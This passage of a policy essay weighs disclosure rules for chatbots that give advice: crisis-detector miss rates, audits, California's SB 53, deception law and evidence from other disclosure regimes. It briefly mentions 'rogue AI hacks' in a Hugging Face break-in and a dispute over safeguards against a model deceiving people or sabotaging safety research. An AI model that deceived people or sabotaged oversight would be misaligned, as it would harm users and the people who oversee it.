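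Anthropic had drawn the same distinction between its chatbot and its API in 2024. Two years later, outsiders were still finding out about such differences after they had published their results. A deployer should have to list every way of reaching its product and the safeguards that work in each. The example chatbot's list could look like this, with invented entries:

| How people reach the chatbot | Crisis detector | Helpline | Miss rate |
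|---|---|---|---|
| Website or phone app, by text | On | Banner on screen | 5% |
| Phone app, by voice | On, reading a transcript | The voice reads out the number | Not measured |
| Another company's app, through the API | Off unless that company turns it on | None | Not measured |

### Auditors, inspectors and whistleblowers

Outside testers can't see real conversations, failed tests that the deployer never registered, or complaints it ignored. An auditor with access to the deployer's records can check all three. For the example chatbot, an auditor could draw a new random sample of conversations, have clinicians mark them, and compare the miss rate with the published real-use rate of 6.7%.

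In California, Adam's Law requires audits from 2029. New state laws also create a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In October, Johnson reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits but that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

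As in financial auditing, an auditor that the deployer chooses and pays has a reason to please it. The regulator could instead assign an auditor from the registry and bill the deployer. Independent auditors may still be hard to find because the field is so small. Three contributors to the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53 have since moved, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the state office that receives incident reports.

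A regulator can compel a company to hand over records that an auditor can only request. At the end of September, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But a regulator also needs staff who can understand the records. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". To enforce a disclosure rule for advice-giving AI, such staff could make short, unannounced requests, for example for the logs from one named test within a week.

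Some deceptions are visible only to employees, such as private test runs that do not appear in the register or the records. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, as Constantin notes, but the law is about catastrophic risk. A rule on advice-giving AI should expressly protect people who report false safeguard figures, including the contractors and clinicians who mark the tests.

### Who should see what

Deployers can reasonably argue for keeping some details secret, because someone who knows exactly what triggers a detector can stay just below the threshold. This matters most for safeguards against people seeking dangerous information, but distressed users can also try to avoid detection, like the Ash user who invented a private code.

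The argument for openness is that secrecy protects weak safeguards as well as strong ones. Persistent users can often learn a detector's limits by trial and error, but parents and schools can't. Most people who hint at suicide are probably not trying to defeat a detector, so hiding its error rate doesn't protect them. Disclosing that a detector misses 12% of dangerous conversations in Spanish would be very useful to Spanish speakers deciding whether to rely on it, and of little use to anyone trying to evade it.

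So error rates and kinds of failure should be public, while exact rules and thresholds can stay restricted. Three levels of access would cover most of what people need:

| Who has access | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The public | Error rates, known failures, safeguards by interface, the change log, the test register and counts of reported harm |
| Researchers approved by a university or nonprofit | Everything public, plus test conversations, marking instructions, and accounts for testing the finished product at scale |
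| The regulator and its auditors | Everything above, plus exact thresholds and detection rules, unregistered tests, complaints, and samples of real conversations with names removed |

Deployers will be tempted to keep embarrassing facts from the public, and a regulator may go along with this for years, as the FDA did when it kept reports on surgical staplers hidden. A deployer that wants to withhold information should have to publish a description of it and the reason for withholding it, and the regulator should be able to refuse the request. The restriction should also end some time after the deployer retires that version of the AI, when the details would be less useful to anyone trying to evade its safeguards.

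Samples of real conversations need stricter handling than thresholds, because removing a name may not hide the identity of someone who has described their job, illness and divorce. Auditors should read the samples on the deployer's own systems and take away only counts.

### The first year of SB 53

Despite its narrow subject, SB 53 is the best available test of a law that relies on companies' own disclosures. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report, describes how the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies the power to verify those disclosures. On verification, the report concludes mainly that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. It also argues that early choices, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks must be, will shape the law's effect for years.

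Before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Carnegie report is more favourable, but the two positions are compatible because a law can grant the power to investigate without requiring routine checks.

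The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks, from an outside group called the Midas Project. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said this rating triggered a requirement for extra protection against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

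OpenAI denied any violation. It said the framework required the extra safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model could work independently for long periods and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

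Whoever was right, the dispute shows a problem with holding companies to standards they write themselves. If a company's promise is unclear, the company can explain later what it meant. A disclosure rule should therefore define terms such as "miss rate" and "dangerous conversation" and leave the deployer to supply the numbers.

SB 53's reporting duty didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in, and the law's author, Scott Wiener, now says Newsom should have signed his original bill, SB 1047 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual independent audits.

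On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). His office alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on these allegations, and California doesn't appear to have collected any penalty under SB 53 by early December.

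Eleven months is too short to judge whether the law works. But one of the two best-known cases began when an outside group read OpenAI's documents, and the other began when companies disclosed an incident themselves, so neither came from a routine check by the state.

### When a false safety claim is deception

A deployer can break the law by making a false safety claim, even where no AI law applies. Under the test that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, set out in 1983, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The company does not have to intend to mislead anyone, and leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. Companies also need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. State consumer laws are often similar.

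Florida is trying this approach against a chatbot. On June 1, 2026, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they launched ChatGPT using deceptive practices and disregarded safety warnings, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI claiming it's downplaying safety issues* (2026) reports that the 83-page complaint accuses the company of misrepresenting how safe and reliable its products are, and alleges that ChatGPT can facilitate self-harm. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

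Such cases are easier to prove when the claim is precise. The table applies the general test to statements that the example chatbot's deployer might make. A court could judge the middle three differently.

| Statement | Facts | Probably deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| "We care deeply about your safety" | The detector misses 5% of dangerous conversations | No, too vague to disprove |
| "Our detector misses 5%" | An outside test finds 7%, within the published range | No |
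| "Our detector misses 5%" | The deployer ran ten tests and hid the nine worse results | Yes |
| "Our detector misses 5%" | An update raised the rate to 8%, and the deployer left the old figure up | Yes |
| "Everyone in crisis sees a helpline" | About 500 people a month don't | Yes |

Deception law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to publish only vague statements. A law requiring companies to publish specific figures removes that option. Prosecutors can also check those figures against the deployer's records, so the two kinds of law work better together.

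### Setting the penalty

According to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek them. Whether these penalties deter false reports depends on the chance of getting caught. If the state detects one false report in twenty, a false report that carries the maximum fine costs the deployer $50,000 on average. If fixing its detector would cost $300,000, the deployer saves money by lying. Checking half of all reports would raise the average cost to $500,000 without changing the maximum fine. Bad publicity adds to the cost, but only if someone discovers the false report.

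The record on clinical trials suggests that regulators rarely impose large fines, but that formal notices often get missing results posted. A rule on AI advice should therefore start with penalties a regulator would actually impose. The regulator could first publish a notice next to the deployer's summary saying that a figure is missing or disputed. If the deployer didn't correct the figure within two weeks, it would face a daily fine scaled to the number of users. For deliberate falsification, the regulator should be able to bar the deployer from offering the chatbot to new users until an auditor has repeated the tests.

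Deployers should not be fined for honest corrections. A rule that punished corrections like OpenAI's to its HealthBench scores would give companies a reason to leave their mistakes online. The deployer should still have to correct the figure everywhere it used it and tell the buyers who relied on it.

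## Judging whether a disclosure rule works

A deployer could publish accurate figures, pass every inspection and still leave its users no safer. Publishing the example chatbot's 5% miss rate does not by itself help the 500 people a month whom the detector misses. Somebody has to read the figure and respond in a way that gives the deployer a reason to improve. Companies in other fields have often responded to disclosure rules, but not always in ways that helped the public.

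### From publication to safer users

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes disclosure as a cycle in which a company publishes information, users notice and act on it, and the company notices what they did and responds. The rule fails if any of these steps doesn't happen.

They also distinguish a rule that has effects, meaning it changes what people or companies do, from an effective rule, meaning those changes significantly advance its purpose. If Spanish speakers read about the example chatbot's 12% miss rate, stopped using it and sought no other help, the rule would have had an effect but would not have made them safer.

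According to Fung and colleagues, information works best when it fits into decisions people already make. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window reaches customers as they choose where to eat. By contrast, US states achieved little by making hospitals disclose medical errors. Errors were hard to distinguish from unavoidable complications, most patients kept relying on their doctors and relatives, and few people witnessed each error. Chatbots have the first two problems, but the third is smaller because the deployer can record every conversation.

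Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, went on to analyse eighteen disclosure policies and concluded that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". An evaluator therefore needs to measure each link separately:

| Link | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer publishes | Share of required entries that contain a number, and whether outsiders can reproduce it | Most entries read "not measured" |
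| Somebody reads | Visits to the summary, and its use by journalists, researchers, schools and regulators | Only the deployer's competitors open it |
| The reader acts | Users who seek other help, buyers who reject the product, inquiries that regulators open | Readers remember the miss rate but behave as before |
| The deployer responds | Changes to safeguards, and miss rates in an independent test | The published rate falls but the independent one doesn't |
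| Users are safer | Share of all people in danger who get help, including those the deployer turns away | The miss rate falls because fewer people in danger can use the product |

A disclosure can also work by reaching people who choose chatbots for others. If 2% of a chatbot's million users opened the summary and a tenth of those changed what they did, the summary would affect 2,000 people. One large school district that read it and bought a safer chatbot could affect more.

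### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began giving restaurants a grade card after each inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the effects at 13,544 restaurants. The date when display became compulsory varied by city within the county, which helped separate the effect of the grades from other changes. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

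By these figures, disclosure worked at every step. The study became the standard example of successful disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after it came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that someone cited the fall in illness in 61% of the public debates it identified.

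Ho and colleagues then checked that finding against hospital data from 1983 to 2009, instead of the original five years. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, apparently because of contaminated eggs from one large ranch. Cases were already falling by 1998. That year the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants. Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the southern counties outside Los Angeles, none of which had changed its grading policy, and found the same apparent benefit there.

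The original model also assumed that, outside Los Angeles, foodborne illness followed the same trend as other digestive disorders. Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California and let the two trends differ. This changed the estimated effect of compulsory grades from a fall of about 27% to zero, though the margin of error is wide and includes a fall of up to about 18%.

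In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) found that illness had still fallen markedly in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but not relative to the rest of the south. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Ho and colleagues had tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation because it was largely confined to the south.

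Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue. But Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to show that kitchens really were cleaner and that inspectors hadn't just become more generous. Without that fall, the higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens. The Transparency Policy Project, run by Fung, Graham and Weil, notes some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and that grades in San Diego became inflated. An evaluator should be just as suspicious of a falling miss rate that only the deployer has measured.

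There is better evidence that customers respond to grades they see while choosing what to buy. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment with San Francisco and the review site Yelp. Posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second alert. A regulator could similarly require app stores to display an alert for chatbots with the highest miss rates.

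### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill its patients were. It later added figures for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania introduced similar report cards in 1992. But surgeons can often tell when a patient is sicker than the records suggest, and can improve their scores by turning such patients away. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

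*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart attack patients in the two states with those elsewhere between 1987 and 1994. The study followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, with or without surgery, so that surgeons' choices about whom to operate on would not affect who was included.

Bypass operations became more common, but only among healthier patients. Among patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from a base of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points from 5.5%. Deaths in this group rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other.

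When Dranove and colleagues counted only the patients who had surgery, as earlier researchers had, the report cards appeared to reduce deaths by about one percentage point. They attribute this to surgeons operating on healthier people. The report cards did have one benefit, in that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals. The study covers only the first few years, so it can't show whether hospitals improved later.

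A chatbot deployer could avoid difficult cases even more easily than a surgeon could. Suppose the example chatbot's deployer closes the accounts of users who have repeatedly shown signs of crisis. These users account for 4,000 of the 10,000 dangerous conversations each month and 400 of the 500 that the detector misses. The miss rate falls from 5% to 1.7% (100 of 6,000) with no change to the detector. But the number of dangerous conversations in which the chatbot offers no banner rises from 500 to 4,100, counting the 4,000 that can no longer take place.

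A deployer could make its figures look better in the same way by dropping support for Spanish or banning teenagers. An evaluator should therefore start with everyone who tries to use the product, and count blocking a user in danger as a failure unless the deployer directs that person to help.

### Factories and power plants

The US Toxics Release Inventory has required factories to publish their toxic emissions every year since the late 1980s. Congress created it after the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, according to The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?*. Reported emissions have since fallen, and many people credit the inventory.

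*Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* tested that belief by linking the inventory to census records for individual oil refineries. It concludes that people have overestimated the inventory's effect and underestimated the benefits of conventional limits on other pollutants. Where disclosure did lead refineries to clean up, it was most probably because state and local governments used the data. Few residents could have used the data themselves. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp explain in *Information Disclosure Policy* that the raw data are so complex that states began producing their own summaries.

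Companies estimate their own emissions. Fung and colleagues accept that manufacturers reduced their overall releases, but note that some made only "paper" changes to definitions or estimating methods. Others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that could be more toxic. A deployer could make a paper change by redefining what counts as a dangerous conversation.

Power plants are a clearer example of companies moving a problem to where they don't have to report it. Since 2010, US plants that emit more than 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions publicly. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* found that these plants reduced their emission rates by 7%, with a stronger effect at plants owned by publicly traded companies. But some owners also had smaller plants that didn't have to report, and emission rates at those plants rose by 25%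 to 60%, according to the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants*. These percentages don't show whether total emissions rose or fell, because the smaller plants emit much less to begin with.

If a rule covered only the text version of a chatbot, a deployer might improve that version and neglect the voice version or the API. So the evaluator should also test some products and interfaces the rule leaves out.

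### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Human advisers also have to disclose things that might make their advice worse, such as a doctor's payments from a drug company. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that disclosure can backfire. In their experiment, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with the help of an adviser who had better information. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough, and earned less than people who weren't told about the incentive.

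Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report the same pattern in an experiment with house prices and offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

Disclosure can make bad advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, advisers recommended the worse of two prize draws because they would profit from it. Disclosing this conflict of interest raised the share of people who followed the advice from 52% to 81%, although they trusted it less. They felt uncomfortable refusing because it would imply that the adviser was corrupt. This pressure eased when people could decide in private or after a delay, so it probably matters less for someone alone with a chatbot.

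The results change when advisers can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them how many were filled in. Advisees saw only nine of the dots and won $5 if their estimate was within ten of the true number. Advisers with a conflict earned up to $10 if that estimate was too high. They could decline the conflict in the second experiment but not in the first.

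| | No disclosure | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict unavoidable: advisers who gave biased advice | 33% | 67% |
| Conflict unavoidable: people who estimated correctly | 27% | 13% |
| Conflict avoidable: advisers who accepted it | 63% | 33% |
| Conflict avoidable: people who estimated correctly | 14% | 35% |

The drop from 27% to 13% could be due to chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant. Many advisers declined the conflict of interest so they would have nothing bad to disclose, and most of those who declined gave ethical reasons.

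Other experiments found that disclosure reduces bias when people can punish bad advisers or learn from several rounds of feedback. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) objects that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. A real doctor who overprescribes a drug may sincerely believe in it, and patients can rarely prove otherwise. Concern for reputation doesn't reliably prevent biased advice either. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) studied advisers who cared about their reputations and still concluded that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse.

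These experiments are only indirect evidence about chatbots, because they concern conflicts of interest and not error rates. Disclosing a crisis detector's miss rate doesn't itself make the detector miss more people, though its makers might become less careful once users have been warned. The dot experiments suggest that disclosure is most useful for things a deployer can choose to change. A deployer can't eliminate its miss rate, but it can add a crisis detector to its voice version, test in Spanish, or stop earning commission on the pension it recommends, so that it no longer has to disclose those problems.

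Since 2020, American brokers have had to give ordinary investors a short relationship summary that covers the brokers' fees and conflicts of interest. An evaluation of that rule should check whether brokers eliminated any of those conflicts, as well as whether customers understood the summary.

### Disclosure or a duty of care

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider have called disclosure a "spectacular failure", as Ho and colleagues note. They once held up the Los Angeles grades as a model of simplification, but later expressed doubts about the fall in illness. Loewenstein and colleagues are less sweeping in their criticism. They think people deserve accurate information, but that more of it generally does little to improve decisions, and they worry that disclosure will replace stronger measures.

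Campaigners for child safety want one such measure, a duty of care. In *It's Time for Accountability* (November 30, 2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to make chatbot companies take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. Families could then sue companies that didn't. The group notes that in October the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk", partly because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group argues that a duty of care would probably have led OpenAI to catch this before release, which is plausible but untested.

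Ambrose (2026) argues for a lighter approach in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. The paper recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and more control for parents instead of bans and age checks for everyone. But the only disclosure in its list of recommendations concerns paid content, and it advises against relying on warning labels, so it only weakly supports the idea that publishing miss rates would be enough.

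A better argument for disclosure is that experts and journalists read what is disclosed on users' behalf. The refinery study supports this, since governments seem to have made the most use of the emissions data. *Perceived barriers to effective implementation of public reporting of hospital performance data* also provides some support, citing reviews that suggest hospitals make changes when their results become public. It is uncertain whether patients choose differently or become healthier. Companies may also act to protect their reputations before any customer leaves.

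The critics are largely right about individual users, but companies do respond to disclosure. Power plants cut their reported emission rates, and advisers avoided conflicts of interest they would have had to reveal. The more serious problem is that surgeons and power companies improved their published numbers in ways that left other people worse off. A duty of care could help, because a deployer that closed the accounts of suicidal users to improve its miss rate might have to defend that decision in court.

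The two approaches also depend on each other. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to meet a duty of care and publish the results of their safety tests relating to minors. A family suing over a missed crisis could much more easily show that the harm was foreseeable if the deployer had already published test results showing that failure. But a company might then prefer not to look for failures, so the rule would have to make the most important tests compulsory.

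### What is known about AI disclosure laws

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have measured whether a legal duty to disclose changed how AI companies behave or how many users came to harm. The Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks what companies publish, not whether their products become safer as a result. It is too early to expect much evidence, because most state laws on companion chatbots take effect in 2027, and deployers don't start reporting to California until July of that year.

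Researchers could use Transluce's August 2026 results as a baseline for judging those laws. Repeating the test in late 2027 would show whether chatbots had improved, but not whether the laws were responsible. ChatGPT's handling of psychosis and mania improved sharply with OpenAI's October 2025 update, before SB 243 took effect. If a disclosure law had taken effect that September, it would have seemed to cause the improvement. The restaurant grades probably got credit for the end of the salmonella outbreak in a similar way.

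### An evaluation for a new rule

A regulator can avoid this problem by introducing the rule in stages. Suppose the rule will cover 120 deployers. The regulator pairs companies of similar size and randomly picks one from each pair to start publishing in January 2028. The other starts a year later. If other changes make all chatbots safer in 2028, both groups should improve, and the difference between them shows what the rule added.

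The lottery should be among companies, not states. Most chatbots work the same way everywhere, so a company that improved its detector for users in Colorado would probably improve it for users in Utah too. Adam's Law in California also staggers its audits by exempting smaller companies at first, but small and large companies differ in too many ways for a fair comparison.

Half of users would wait a year for any benefits, and some people will object to that. The regulator could limit the delay to the new publication duties and require crisis protocols from every company immediately. Since nobody knows whether publication helps, and many rules give companies time to prepare anyway, a one-year delay to find out seems reasonable.

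| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Summer 2027 | The evaluator registers the main outcome and the method of analysis, then tests all 120 products |
| January 2028 | The first 60 deployers start publishing |
| July 2028 | Second test, with new conversations |
| December 2028 | Third test, which provides the main comparison |
| January 2029 | The other 60 deployers start publishing |
| December 2029 | Fourth test, to see whether the second group has caught up |

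The main outcome should be the share of simulated users in danger who get no help from the finished product. An outside group should write the test conversations, keep them secret and run some of them through unmarked accounts. At VERA-MH's price, four rounds would cost about $106,000, though testing finished apps would add to this.

The study would be large enough to detect a moderate improvement. Suppose the products fail to help 15% of these users on average, and most products fail between 5% and 25%. With 200 conversations per product, the December 2028 test alone would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points between the groups. Adjusting for each product's 2027 result would reduce the detectable difference to about 4 points if the results of the two tests are strongly correlated (0.7).

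Suicides and serious injuries matter most, but they are too rare to be the main outcome. If the first group would have had 40 such cases in a year without the rule, chance alone could easily move the count by 12 in either direction, while a 20% reduction would prevent only eight. The evaluator would need about 350 cases in the comparison group to detect that reduction reliably. When Ho and colleagues planned a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied so much by chance that the trial would probably have missed even a 20% fall.

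Complaints and reports of harm are also a poor main outcome, because a rule that makes reporting easier should increase them. The evaluator should still collect them, along with visits to the summaries, decisions by schools and other buyers, and the number of users each deployer turns away. It should also test a few exempt products. If miss rates rise in those products while falling in covered ones, companies may be moving the problem to exempt products instead of solving it.

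These measurements would also help the regulator decide what to change. If hardly anyone opens the summaries, it could move the key figures into app stores or send them directly to schools. If published miss rates fall but independently measured rates don't, the regulator needs tighter definitions and more inspections. If people read accurate figures and act on them but deployers still don't improve, further disclosure is unlikely to help. The regulator should then set a maximum miss rate.
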